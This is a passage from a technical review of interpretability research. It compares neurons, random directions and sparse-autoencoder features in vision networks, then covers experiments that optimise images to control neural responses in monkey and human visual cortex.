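They then replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random, mutually perpendicular directions. This rotation loses no information, because the next layer could reverse it and the network would classify every image as before. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. A longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in two networks and finds that single channels match most concepts better than the rotated directions do.

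The measures differ enough to explain much of the disagreement. Szegedy and colleagues asked only whether the top images share something, and a viewer can nearly always name something. They describe one random direction as sensitive to an "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke", which sounds like two features, although they describe one of their single neurons similarly. They also looked at only about ten images per direction, and a direction's top ten can be coherent even when the images ranked below them are not. By comparison, AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 13 by 13 positions, so the top 0.5 per cent across 10,000 images is 8,450 positions.

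The stricter measure has its own bias. It leaves out any pattern that nobody labelled, and it counts a concept once even if many directions detect it. The 80 per cent drop therefore doesn't mean that 80 per cent of the rotated directions were meaningless.

*Feature Visualization* partly supports both papers, reporting that random directions often seem interpretable but less often than neurons do. It also shows that a single neuron can respond to several different things. Channel 55 of stage 4e in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a neuron in another classifier whose optimised image was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, whatever the starting point of the optimisation. An image optimised for one neuron can therefore look just like an image optimised jointly for two.

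### An index based on similar images

If some neurons are mixtures, some combinations of neurons should undo the mixing. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, searched for such combinations instead of drawing directions at random. They scored each direction $u$ by how much its top $M = 5$ dataset images resemble each other:

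$$II(u) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \mathrm{sim}(x_j, x_k)$$

They call this the interpretability index. Its main similarity measure, LPIPS, compares the activations that two images cause in a separate pretrained network. The index is in arbitrary units, so its values are only meaningful for comparing directions.

To check their similarity measure, Klindt and colleagues used an experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues in which people saw nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that barely do. Participants then picked which of two new images also activates it strongly. Klindt and colleagues had a program choose the new image closest to any of the nine strong ones. In the early layers of ResNet-50, the program's agreement with people's choices had an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Agreement was worse in later layers, so they ran most of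 their other analyses on an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories.

That layer has 256 channels. The researchers averaged each channel over its positions and grouped the images by their activations using K-means clustering, which represents each group by its centre. The centres scored higher on the index than single neurons, and the number of centres (128, 256 or 512) made little difference. The result for 512 is the most relevant to superposition because it means the layer has twice as many readable directions as neurons, although some of those directions could be near-duplicates. The gain also appeared when they clustered using only the highest-scoring half of the neurons or only the lowest-scoring half.

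The clusters have a built-in advantage because k-means groups images that cause similar activations, and in an early layer such images are likely to look alike. The index also compares whole images, so a perfect wheel detector might score badly if its top images showed a bus, a pram, a bicycle and a tractor, while a cluster that bundles several properties, such as a brown animal on green grass, would score well.

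Klindt and colleagues found that clusters were already easier to interpret than single neurons before training, so this gap alone isn't evidence that the network learned to store features on combinations of neurons. In the untrained network, colour best predicted which images activate a neuron or cluster, but in the trained network the category label was a better predictor. This shift is stronger evidence of learning.

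These results fit with those of Bau and colleagues because a cluster centre is a carefully chosen mixture of neurons, while a random direction is a typical one. Random directions may be harder to interpret than single neurons, which may in turn be harder to interpret than the best combinations. However, no study here compared all three on the same scale, and the two measures work best at opposite ends of a network. Human raters accepted 71 per cent of the labels that Bau and colleagues' method assigned in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, but only 37 per cent in its first.

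Combining two interpretable directions usually doesn't produce another interpretable one. When Klindt and colleagues moved in steps from one cluster centre to a distant one, the interpretability index fell sharply in between. Adding two features will probably have a similar effect, at least with images from a dataset, because few photographs may lie halfway between two well-separated groups.

Single neurons may be interpretable because the ReLU acts on each one separately. If two neurons have activations of 3 and −2, they become 3 and 0, so the first neuron has to represent the image alone. Neurons that are often active when the others are inactive should then be the most interpretable, and their interpretability index was indeed higher. The ReLU doesn't act separately on the directions produced by a random rotation.

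### Pairs that gain from being added

The same index can test pairs directly. Klindt and colleagues rescaled the activations of each neuron to the same mean and spread, added them in pairs, and compared the index of the sum with that of the better neuron:

$$\mathrm{Synergy}(a, b) = II(a + b) - \max[II(a), II(b)]$$

A layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs. Most pairs had negative synergy, meaning that the top images for the sum of the two neurons were less alike than those for the more coherent neuron alone. A minority had positive synergy, and in the two pairs with the highest synergy, the top images for the sum are visibly more coherent than those for either neuron. Correlated neurons had slightly higher synergy on average, but some uncorrelated pairs also had very coherent top images.

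Chance alone would produce a minority of pairs with positive synergy, so the size of that minority matters. If the index of the sum were an independent draw from the same distribution as the other two, it would be the highest of the three a third of the time. Positive synergies are therefore interesting only if they exceed that share or persist on a second set of images. Because each score is based on five images, luck probably also contributed to the scores of the two best pairs out of 32,640.

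Klindt and colleagues found that the neurons with the highest interpretability index gained the least from being combined with another neuron, and suggest that any partner would dilute them. Part of this relation follows from the definition of synergy, which subtracts the score of the better neuron. Raising $II(a)$ therefore lowers the synergy of every pair in which $a$ is the better neuron, even if the score of the summed pair stays the same.

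The main limitation for joint activation maximisation is that all of these scores come from dataset images, which Klindt and colleagues chose because people find synthesised images harder to interpret. A pair with high synergy might still give a muddled optimised image, and a pair with low synergy might give a clear one if the dataset lacks the combination. Nobody seems to have calculated synergy from optimised images, although it would only take the same formula and a few such images per neuron and per pair.

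### Dictionary features instead of neurons

K-means assigns each image to exactly one group. A sparse autoencoder instead describes a vector of activations $h$ as a sum of several features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the standard form:

$$h \approx Dz \qquad\qquad z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}})$$

The columns of $D$ are the dictionary's feature directions, the entries of $z$ are the feature activations, and training keeps most of these at zero. To visualise feature $k$, a researcher maximises $z_k$ and computes the gradient through both the encoder and the network. If $\sigma$ is a ReLU and features 1 and 2 are both active, their sum is

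$$z_1 + z_2 = (w_1 + w_2)\cdot h + b_1 + b_2$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are rows of $W_{\text{in}}$. This is still a weighted sum of neurons, so it can still drop a feature. What has changed is that training has chosen the weights, rather than a researcher picking two channels that look interesting.

An image for two dictionary features can be optimised for the sum of their activations, $z_1 + z_2$, or for the sum of their decoder columns, $d_1 + d_2$. These targets can produce different images because the autoencoder detects a feature using the encoder row $w_k$, which can differ from the decoder column $d_k$ that the feature contributes to the layer.

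Most of the evidence that dictionary features are easier to interpret than neurons comes from language models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) found random features significantly more interpretable than random neurons. For 82 per cent of its features, the most similar neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so the features weren't just relabelled neurons. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), paid raters also found features easier to interpret. In *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), features scored about four times as high as neurons on average, but part of that ratio comes from averaging over the many neurons that a single fact activates. Among strongly activated units, features scored about 0.7 and neurons below 0.4.

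Older work on word meanings also found that sparsity makes representations easier to interpret. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes a 2012 experiment that compared sparse word vectors with vectors from a standard compression method. Both predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well, but precision on a test of interpretability was 92 per cent for the sparse vectors and 46 per cent for the others. Like the rotation of AlexNet, this shows that representations can contain similar amounts of information but differ in how easily people can interpret them.

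The evidence is less settled for vision models. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained three types of sparse autoencoder on three vision models and three datasets. They had a language model read captions of image patches, guess what a feature responds to, and predict its activation on other patches. The average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across the 27 combinations. This score did not correlate strongly with any of the standard measures, including another designed to measure interpretability. Whether dictionary features in a vision model count as "more interpretable" therefore depends heavily on the measure used.

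*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) returned to the question of random directions by freezing parts of the autoencoder at random values and training the rest. The resulting features scored about as well as those of fully trained autoencoders on all four types of evaluation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar result when the network itself is random. Together with Klindt and colleagues' results on untrained networks, these findings make it hard to infer from a readable feature that the network learned it or uses it.

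A dictionary feature may also be a mixture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the data, an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations can't reliably separate them. An image of a single dictionary feature could then show two things at once, just as every image of a dumbbell also showed an arm.

### Optimising for several dictionary features

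Published joint images of dictionary features are rare. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025), for example, maximises one feature at a time. The image for one feature develops from noise into round shapes and then recognisable golf balls.

The clearest joint images come from an undated web article, *Playing with Vision Embeddings*. It uses a small version of DINOv3, a vision model that turns each image into an embedding of 384 numbers, and a dictionary of 12,288 features. The article's method adds the decoder directions of two features and optimises an image so that its embedding points in the same direction as the sum. Combining corn kernels with a triumphal arch gives an arch made of corn, while combining corn kernels with screws gives screws lying on corn.

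Both targets are sums of two directions, yet one image fuses the features and the other puts them side by side. A likely reason is that corn can serve as the surface of an arch, whereas corn and screws are both small objects with their own shape and texture. The black-and-white mosaic was easy for the same reason. The layout could also be accidental, because the model compresses the whole image into 384 numbers, and these might be very similar for an arch made of corn and an arch next to a pile of corn. The article doesn't show repeated runs for these pairs. Making both versions of each picture by hand and measuring which is closer to the target would test this.

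The distinction is less sharp at intermediate weights, where the same pair can fuse at one setting and partly separate at another. At 70 per cent corn and 30 per cent screws, the kernels have a silver sheen and a slight spiral pattern. At 30 per cent corn and 70 per cent screws, ordinary screws lie next to orange, corn-like ones.

For text, there are no pixels to adjust gradually, so programs search for words instead. Thompson and colleagues' method from *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) keeps a population of prompts that trade off activation against natural-sounding text, and ContextBench (2025) provides 102 dictionary features for testing such methods. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, combine two types of search and apply them to Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. For two features with activations $f_1$ and $f_2$, they maximise

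$$\left(f_1^{0.1} + f_2^{0.1}\right)^{10}$$

This objective, which they take from earlier work, strongly rewards prompts that activate both features:

| Activations | Plain sum | ADAPT's objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 1.9 and 0.1 | 2 | 497 |
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 2 |

This objective is highest at the balanced point of the trade-off curve $y_1^p + y_2^p = 1$ whenever $p$ is above 0.1, while the dot-times-cosine objective with an exponent of 4 needs $p$ above one third. However, it is worse at keeping the two activations equal, since a prompt with activations of 1.9 and 0.1 still gets almost half the top score.

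One pair that Cardoso and colleagues tested combined a feature for Marvel superhero films with a feature for magnets. The search found a prompt containing "Stark magnet", which fits both because Tony Stark is a character in the films. The search failed for other pairs, and they explain that two features which each respond to a specific word may be impossible to activate at the same position, since only one word can be there. This conflict reflects where the program measures the activations more than how the model relates the two ideas. The search worked better when one feature responded to a single word and the other to a wider context.

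They describe the experiment as brief and show three pairs. Failures are also hard to interpret, because text searches are unreliable. Several runs of an older method from the same prompt typically ended with activations that differed by about 20 per cent of the highest activation found in a dataset.

A different extension compares one feature across several networks. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) train a single dictionary of 6,144 features for three vision models (DinoV2, SigLIP and ViT). Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but the feature activations computed from one model must also help to reconstruct the activations of the other two. More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three models. The researchers also optimise one image per model for the same feature, which they call coordinated activation maximisation.

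The images differed between models in ways that a shared label would hide. Curves and other simple patterns appeared at a larger scale for DinoV2 than for the other models. For a feature that responded to brown grass, some models' images also contained birds. The method optimises each model's image separately, so one model's objective can't conflict with another's, as the objectives for two channels in one image can. Optimising one image to maximise the sum of the feature's activations in all three models would show whether the feature can activate strongly in all of them at once.

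### How features combine inside a network

Images in which features fuse, conflict or sit side by side don't establish how the network combines those features, because even strictly linear features can produce a patchwork. Researchers hold several views about this, based mostly on evidence from other methods.

Under the linear representation hypothesis, in the version Chiaburu and colleagues discuss, a layer's activations are a sum of a few features from a large set. The features have nearly perpendicular directions, and each direction corresponds to something people can understand. On this view, the car and dog features in InceptionV1 are separate, and studying a neuron that responds to both is a poor way to find them.

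The best support is that such sums reproduce real activations well. In one type of autoencoder that Chiaburu and colleagues trained, fewer than 1 per cent of the dictionary's features were active at a time, yet they accounted for 89 to 99 per cent of the variation in activations. Thasarathan and colleagues also cite a study of InceptionV1's early layers in which sparse autoencoders revealed features that researchers had expected but not previously found. But good reconstruction doesn't guarantee understandable features. In Chiaburu and colleagues' autoencoders, sparser codes tended to go with more overlap between the dictionary's directions, whereas the hypothesis requires both sparse codes and little overlap.

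**Some features need more than one direction.** A layer might represent the tilt of a line as a point on a circle, with coordinates $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. Maximising their sum gives a single line at 45 degrees, which is one value of a single feature rather than a blend of two features. A dictionary could still cover the circle with many separate directions, each for a narrow range of angles. The autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues arranged features with circular correlations, which shows that training can produce this kind of geometry.

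*Playing with Vision Embeddings* describes two strawberry features in a vision model, one that responds to a single large strawberry and another that responds to many small ones. As a strawberry in the image shrinks from 224 pixels, the first feature weakens and the second strengthens, as one would expect if the model represents size continuously and the dictionary has divided it into separate features. But size doesn't fully explain the difference, since slicing a large strawberry reduced the first feature from 0.51 to 0.07 and the second only from 0.22 to 0.16. Chiaburu and colleagues cite work from 2026 that argues for studying curved surfaces of related activations instead of single directions.

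*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling up a layer's activations can switch later neurons on or off. A direction with one meaning in its own layer may therefore have several different effects in later layers.

Even a correct dictionary of features doesn't specify what later layers do when two features occur together. A single number per unit can also hide these interactions. Good recent evidence comes from the digit network studied by Liu and colleagues, in which strong excitatory and inhibitory paths from one neuron nearly cancelled.

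Flovik's experiments with dictionary features are suggestive but don't test it. One feature, for tower-like shapes, was active for both churches and petrol pumps. Weakening its influence reduced accuracy on petrol pumps, had little effect on churches, and slightly improved accuracy on chain saws. The network can probably still recognise churches from other features, such as stained glass. Flovik interprets the improvement on chain saws as a sign that the tower feature inhibits that category. But the method weakens every final-layer weight attached to the neurons the feature uses, so it also affects other features that share those neurons. The dictionary also describes the last layer before the class scores. Each score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so features at that stage can only add to a score or subtract from it.

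To look for a real interaction, a researcher would have to set features in an earlier layer and record a later activation $S$ with both present, with each alone, and with neither:

$$\Delta = S(1,1) - S(1,0) - S(0,1) + S(0,0)$$

If the later activation adds the two features, $\Delta$ is 0. If the neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, $\Delta$ is 1. The test needs no optimised image. A joint image could help us choose which pairs to test, and photographs that already contain both features would show whether the interaction matters in ordinary use.

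## Tests on brains

Experiments on brains can test whether a model correctly predicts the response to an optimised image. On an artificial network there is no prediction to test, because the program that optimises the image computes the resulting activations exactly. Researchers record how cells in an animal's visual system respond to a set of images, and fit a model that predicts these responses from the pixels. They then optimise a new image on the model, show it to the animal and record again. If two cells respond together as the model predicted, the combination also occurs in the brain, on an image that may look nothing like the ones used to fit the model.

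Much of this work uses macaque monkeys. In their brains, as in ours, visual signals pass through a series of areas, from V1 through V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Cells in V1 respond to simple patterns such as edges, while cells in IT respond to complex shapes and objects. A cell's activation is its firing rate, the number of brief electrical pulses (spikes) it produces per second.

### One site on, the others off

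Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, tried to control neural activity in V4 with synthesised images. Their first goal was to push a single recording site beyond its natural maximum. Their second, joint goal was to drive one site while holding the others at baseline. They describe this independent control as unprecedented but "not yet perfect". Their 2018 conference paper, *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis*, had already described the method and its results in two monkeys. All the counts below come from that paper.

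The researchers implanted 96 electrodes in V4 of each monkey and found 75 sites with reliable responses, 50 in one animal and 25 in the other. The monkeys viewed 640 images, each showing a computer-rendered object in front of an unrelated photograph. They then predicted each site's firing rate as a weighted sum of features from the third convolutional layer of AlexNet. Each site therefore corresponds to a direction in that layer's activation space, so driving even one site is a joint objective over the layer's features.

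For the first goal, they ran 700 steps of gradient ascent from random noise, with five different starts per site. The second goal adds a constraint on the other sites. A simple way to write it is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \Big(y_t(x) - \lambda \sum_{j \neq t} \big(y_j(x) - b_j\big)^2\Big)$$

where $y_t$ is the predicted rate of the target site, $y_j$ that of another site, $b_j$ that site's baseline, and $\lambda$ the importance of keeping the others quiet. Bashivan and colleagues defined the baseline as the response to the noise image from which the ascent starts.

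Most of the sites in the published examples have overlapping receptive fields, so the image needs a pattern that excites the target site and has little effect on its neighbours. This would be easy if the receptive fields were separate.

The table combines the two monkeys and covers the 62 sites whose responses stayed consistent from day to day.

| Outcome | Other sites free | Other sites held at baseline |
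|---|---|---|
| Optimisation on the model failed | 3 (5%) | 21 (34%) |
| Target exceeded 95% of its natural maximum | 54 (87%) | 33 (53%) |
| Target exceeded its natural maximum | 41 (66%) | 19 (31%) |

Holding the neighbours at baseline roughly halved the share of sites that exceeded their natural maximum. Some of that drop may come from fewer attempts, since the paper describes the joint optimisation as run once per target. The natural maximum is the highest response to the 640 images, so a larger collection would probably have raised it.

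These counts don't measure how quiet the other sites were. Bashivan and colleagues show that separately, with examples in which the joint images activated the target more selectively than the images made for the first goal did. They conclude that sites with overlapping receptive fields can be controlled partly independently of each other.

Much of the difference between the columns arose before the monkeys saw any images. For a third of the targets, the ascent found no image that the model predicted would raise the target above its response to noise while keeping the others at baseline. The monkeys were never shown images for those combinations, so the experiment can't show whether their brains could produce them. The test can therefore reveal combinations that the model wrongly predicts, but not those it wrongly rules out.

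### Moving a population in a chosen direction

A later experiment in IT measured the gap between predicted and achieved control more directly. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, started from photographs instead of noise and made small changes to them. They treated the firing rates of about ten sites as a point in a space with one axis per site, and chose a direction $u$ of length 1 in which to move that point. If $\Delta$ is the change in the rates between the original photograph and the altered one, the intended effect and the side effects are

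$$\Delta \cdot u \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta - (\Delta \cdot u)\,u$$

When $u$ lies along one axis, the goal is to raise one site's response while the other sites respond to the altered photograph as they did to the original. The V4 experiment instead aimed to keep the other sites at baseline. When $u$ lies between axes, the goal is to raise several sites' responses in set proportions.

On the first day, the researchers recorded responses to photographs. They fitted the model and optimised the changes overnight, and the next day they tested the changes on photographs they had not used for fitting. They ran six such experiments in three monkeys. In one example, a site that produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second on the original photographs averaged 514 on the altered ones, while responses at the other six recorded sites typically changed little.

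They also tested directions that combine several sites, with ten directions and 50 photographs in each of four experiments. They measured effects in units of $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the responses to natural images. The intended effect was typically $2.7\sigma$, 153 per cent larger than the side effects on a single photograph, so the side effects were about $1.1\sigma$. During optimisation they had limited the predicted side effects to $0.5\sigma$, and the real ones were at least twice that limit. The model also generally overestimated the intended effect.

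The model was better at predicting which combinations are hard. In simulations, the achievable shift ranged from about 4 to $10\sigma$ depending on the direction, and directions that were easier in the model generally also produced larger shifts in the monkeys. This parallels the trade-offs that Hamblin and colleagues found between pairs of neurons in InceptionV1. It also makes the V4 failures somewhat more informative, because a combination that is hard to reach in a good model is probably hard to reach in the brain, at least with similar images.

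Gaziv and colleagues describe the image changes as nearly imperceptible, and the changes differed greatly between photographs even for the same direction in neural space. When the researchers searched the model for one fixed change that would work on any photograph, the predicted net effect was about zero. If IT responses were a linear function of the pixels, adding the same pattern would shift the population response by the same amount every time. In the model, then, no single picture represents a given direction. An image can produce the intended combination of responses without showing a viewer which features are involved.

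Finally, they divided the letters "MIT" into 11 columns and used each column as a target pattern for six sites. They showed the altered photographs in rapid sequences that imitated natural eye movements. The average responses formed a recognisable version of the letters when placed side by side. The neurons don't normally represent letters this way, so the result shows how flexibly their activity can be controlled, not how features combine in ordinary vision.

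### Neurons with an exciting and a suppressing feature

These experiments combine features across several sites, but a single neuron can also depend on two features with opposite effects. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, found many such neurons in macaque V1 and V4. These neurons fire at a raised baseline rate when the monkey looks at a grey screen, and one kind of pattern raises that rate while another lowers it. Suppression can show in the recorded response because the baseline is above zero, unlike the output of an inactive ReLU.

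The researchers recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, with two monkeys for each area. They fitted a model of each neuron, known as a digital twin, using features from a pretrained image classifier. They kept only neurons whose average responses to unseen images correlated above 0.4 with the model's predictions, which left 443 in V1 and 205 in V4. They then looked for suppressing features in the neurons that respond in a graded way to many images, a group that included 168 neurons in V4.

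They found the exciting and suppressing images in two ways:

- Starting from noise, gradient ascent produced an image with the highest predicted response, and the same procedure in reverse produced one with the lowest.
- A search through 1.2 million ImageNet photographs found the ones with the highest and lowest predicted responses.

All the images had the same overall contrast within the neuron's receptive field, so a suppressing image could not simply be a fainter one. Karantzas and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't remove every effect of contrast.

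The suppressing images had as much structure as the exciting ones. In V4 they contained particular contours, textures and colours, and the least activating photographs for a neuron resembled each other about as closely as the most activating ones did. Simulations of two textbook types of V1 cell did not reproduce this. The least activating photographs for a simulated simple cell contained its preferred pattern with the light and dark areas shifted, and those for a simulated complex cell had nothing in common.

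To study responses between the two extremes, the researchers gave each of about 200,000 computer-rendered scenes two coordinates. One was its similarity to the neuron's most activating image ($s_+$) and the other its similarity to the least activating image ($s_-$), both according to a program trained to match human judgements. They then fitted a linear function to the neuron's predicted response:

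$$r \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_+ + \beta_2 s_-$$

For many neurons, the response rose smoothly from scenes that resembled only the suppressing image to scenes that resembled only the exciting one. In V4, a scene's similarities to the two images together explained on average 23 per cent of the variance in response for graded neurons and 13 per cent for neurons that respond strongly to only a few images. When random images replaced both, these figures fell to 4 and 2 per cent. For the graded neurons, replacing only one image also made the fit worse, so both features matter.

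More than three quarters of the variance remains unexplained, so the axis is only a rough summary of a neuron's behaviour. The equation also has no term for interactions between the features, so it can't show whether a suppressing pattern has a stronger effect when the exciting one is present, as it would if its main role were to cancel unwanted excitation. Adding the product $s_+ s_-$ to the fit would be a simple first test, provided enough scenes resemble both images. Older experiments in V1 that combine features in one image show that a neuron responds less to its preferred grating when another grating appears with it at right angles.

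Most of this analysis used the digital twins. The direct evidence comes from a smaller set of test images that the monkeys saw, 75 for V1 and 150 for V4. For graded neurons, the image with the lowest predicted response tended to push the recorded firing rate below baseline. The researchers also tested the synthesised images on separately trained models, with a different architecture for V4, whose predictions agreed on which images excite and suppress the neurons. This makes it unlikely that one model's quirks produced the images, but models fitted to the same recordings can share errors.

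Neurons in the same area often shared features, in that an image that strongly excited one strongly suppressed another. The pattern held when the researchers tested images from one monkey's neurons on models of the other monkey's neurons, and they found similar pairs of features in mice. Shared features may partly explain why one site is hard to drive alone, since an image that excites the target is also likely to change its neighbours' activity.

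### Sums across network layers

The weights in a sum across layers are usually arbitrary, but brain recordings offer a way to choose them. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025), people watched two hours of film clips during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. The researchers passed the same clips through InceptionV3 and reduced the activations from 21 layers to about 78,000 numbers, roughly 5,000 per layer. They then predicted each voxel's response from these numbers using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights.

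The resulting weights define the objective. To make an image for a brain region, Shinkle and Lescroart put the weights for each region on a common scale, subtracted the average over five regions, and maximised the weighted sum over 2,500 steps. If $z_t$ holds the target region's weights and $z_j$ those of another region, the subtraction gives

$$z_t - \bar{z} = 0.8\,z_t - 0.2 \sum_{j \neq t} z_j$$

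The objective therefore rewards a response in the target region and penalises responses in the other four. It is a softer version of the V4 goal and has no baseline at which the penalty stops, so lowering another region's predicted response always improves the score, however low that response already is.

In the first scanner test, four of the five regions in each of two people responded more to images made for that region than to images made for the others. The difference was statistically significant in the regions selective for bodies, faces and scenes in one person, but only in the face region in the other. The researchers then made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. The differences were significant for the face and body regions and for V3, an earlier visual area. This second result is stronger because it shows that the images don't depend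 on details of one person's brain.

They also made images for single voxels, which contained high-contrast patches, eyes or buildings depending on the voxel's location. They did not show the images to people in the scanner, so a body-like image made for a group of voxels outside the known body regions is still only a prediction of what those voxels respond to.

Fitted weights are better motivated than weights chosen for their visual effect, but they don't show which layer corresponds to a brain region. If a feature in one layer feeds a similar feature in the next, the two are correlated, and ridge regression tends to divide the weight between them. Different divisions can predict responses to the film clips almost equally well and still produce different images under gradient ascent.

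The comparison between regions also leaves open whether optimisation works better than choosing photographs well. Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, tested this in six people. For each of three regions, they picked the 40 photographs with the highest predicted response out of 72,000 and synthesised 40 more images with an image generator. The two sets did equally well in the face and body regions, and the photographs did better in a region that responds to written words. The synthesised images did better only in two regions that were not the main targets. So synthesis may add little for whole regions if the collection of photographs is large enough. Both kinds of image worked better in people whose responses the model predicted more accurately.

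### Image pairs with a chosen similarity

In *Increasing stimulus similarity drives nonmonotonic representational change in hippocampus*, Wammes, Norman and Turk-Browne (2022) controlled several layers to study how learning changes the brain's representations of two images that always appear one after the other. They hypothesised that the representations move apart if the images are moderately similar, but not if the similarity is low or very high. To test this, they needed pairs of images whose similarity rose in even steps, without the meanings that come with photographs.

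They began with pairs of channels from stage 4e of GoogLeNet whose optimised images caused very different activations. For channels with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, image A maximised $a_1 + c\,a_2$ and image B maximised $c\,a_1 + a_2$, where $c$ is the intended similarity. This alone would not give the right result. With $c = 0.5$, for example, the two objectives' directions in activation space already have a cosine of 0.8. A second phase therefore adjusted both images until the correlation $r_l$ between their activations in each of 12 layers approached a target $r_l^*$, by reducing the squared errors

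$$\sum_{l=1}^{12} (r_l - r_l^*)^2$$

The target ranged from 0 to 1 in eight steps for the top four layers and was always 0.25 for the lower eight. This objective avoids the problem of scale, because a correlation lies between −1 and 1 in every layer, however large the activations are. It also sets a relation between two images rather than maximising a feature in either of them.

In the network's top four layers, the intended and actual correlations matched almost perfectly (0.97 or higher). When 30 people arranged the images on a screen by visual similarity, the average distance between the two images of a pair fell as their intended similarity rose (correlation −0.81).

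The match with brain activity was much weaker. In 41 people, fMRI patterns in two higher visual areas grew more similar as the intended similarity rose, with average correlations of 0.18 and 0.13. Similarity did not rise significantly in IT, which the researchers had also expected to follow the top layers, and it fell slightly in V1. Low correlations are not surprising, because each person saw only eight pairs and fMRI patterns are noisy. The results still show that controlling a network's layers precisely gives only limited control over the corresponding brain areas.

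In the learning experiment, 36 people saw the pairs repeatedly. In the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, the representations of moderately similar images (levels 5 and 6 of 8) became less similar, while those of less similar images did not. At the highest level, the representations seemed to become more similar, but the change was not significant. The predicted curve fitted the dentate gyrus data better than chance, with a correlation of 0.13 between predicted and actual changes in people left out of the fit. It did not reliably fit data from the other parts of the hippocampus. The joint images were useful here without anyone having to interpret what they depict.

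### From a matching response to a mechanism

A researcher can read each neuron of an artificial network separately and without noise, whereas a recording site in V4 or IT may combine spikes from several cells. If a site adds the rates of two neurons, an image that raises one by 10 spikes per second gives the same reading as an image that raises both by 5. An image optimised for the site may therefore be a joint image for cells that respond to different things. Similarly, when a site is held at baseline, one cell's rate may have risen by 4 while the other's fell by 4. Karantzas and colleagues largely avoided this problem by separating the spikes of individual neurons.

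Voxels pool the activity of far more neurons. Wammes and colleagues used cubic voxels 1.5 millimetres wide, each probably containing around a hundred thousand neurons, and Shinkle and Lescroart used voxels with about eight times the volume. If an image with two features drives a voxel strongly, separate groups of neurons may be responding to each feature, with no single neuron responding to the combination. Researchers also measure side effects only where they record, so when ten sites in IT behave as planned, activity in the rest of the area may have changed in ways they did not measure.

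Even a perfect recording of single neurons would not show that the brain combines features as the model does. If a neuron's firing rate falls from 10 spikes per second to 4, other cells may be inhibiting it more, or it may be receiving less excitation. A model can predict the fall with either mechanism. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), which examines digital twins of mouse V1, points out that different architectures can fit similar responses with different internal representations, and that such models don't describe the brain's circuits. Successfully controlling neurons with images is therefore good evidence about which joint responses an image can cause, but much weaker evidence about the connections that cause them.

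Anatomy can narrow the possible causes of the suppression. Karantzas and colleagues cite a reconstruction of more than 1,300 neurons in mouse visual cortex, in which inhibitory cells connect to specific kinds of target instead of suppressing everything nearby. This makes feature-specific inhibition plausible, but the reconstructed neurons are not the ones they recorded. To identify the cause, researchers would need both the responses and the wiring of the same neurons, which some data sets now provide.

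## How far the images can be trusted

A joint image can mislead even when it strongly activates every chosen feature. Viewers may misread it, the network may process it differently from photographs, and some of its content may come from the regulariser.

### What people learn from synthesised images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first controlled test of whether synthesised images help people predict activations inside a network. The study used InceptionV1 and the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. Participants saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating images as references and chose between two new photographs. Klindt and colleagues later used the same task to check their similarity measure. The main experiment had 10 participants. A second experiment,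 with 23, found no significant difference between experts and lay people.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the more specific claim that synthesised images show what causes an activation. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a channel and covered part of each with a square 90 pixels wide. In one copy the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. The 323 crowdsourced participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time in either task.

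| Task | Correct with synthesised images | Correct with photographs | Correct with no reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a photograph, 18 reference images | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| Choosing a photograph, one reference image | 64% | 73% | – |
| Choosing a covered copy, nine reference images | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Synthesised images helped in both tasks, but photographs helped more in the first and about equally in the second, where the gain was small. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible gives about 63 per cent accuracy without any reference images.

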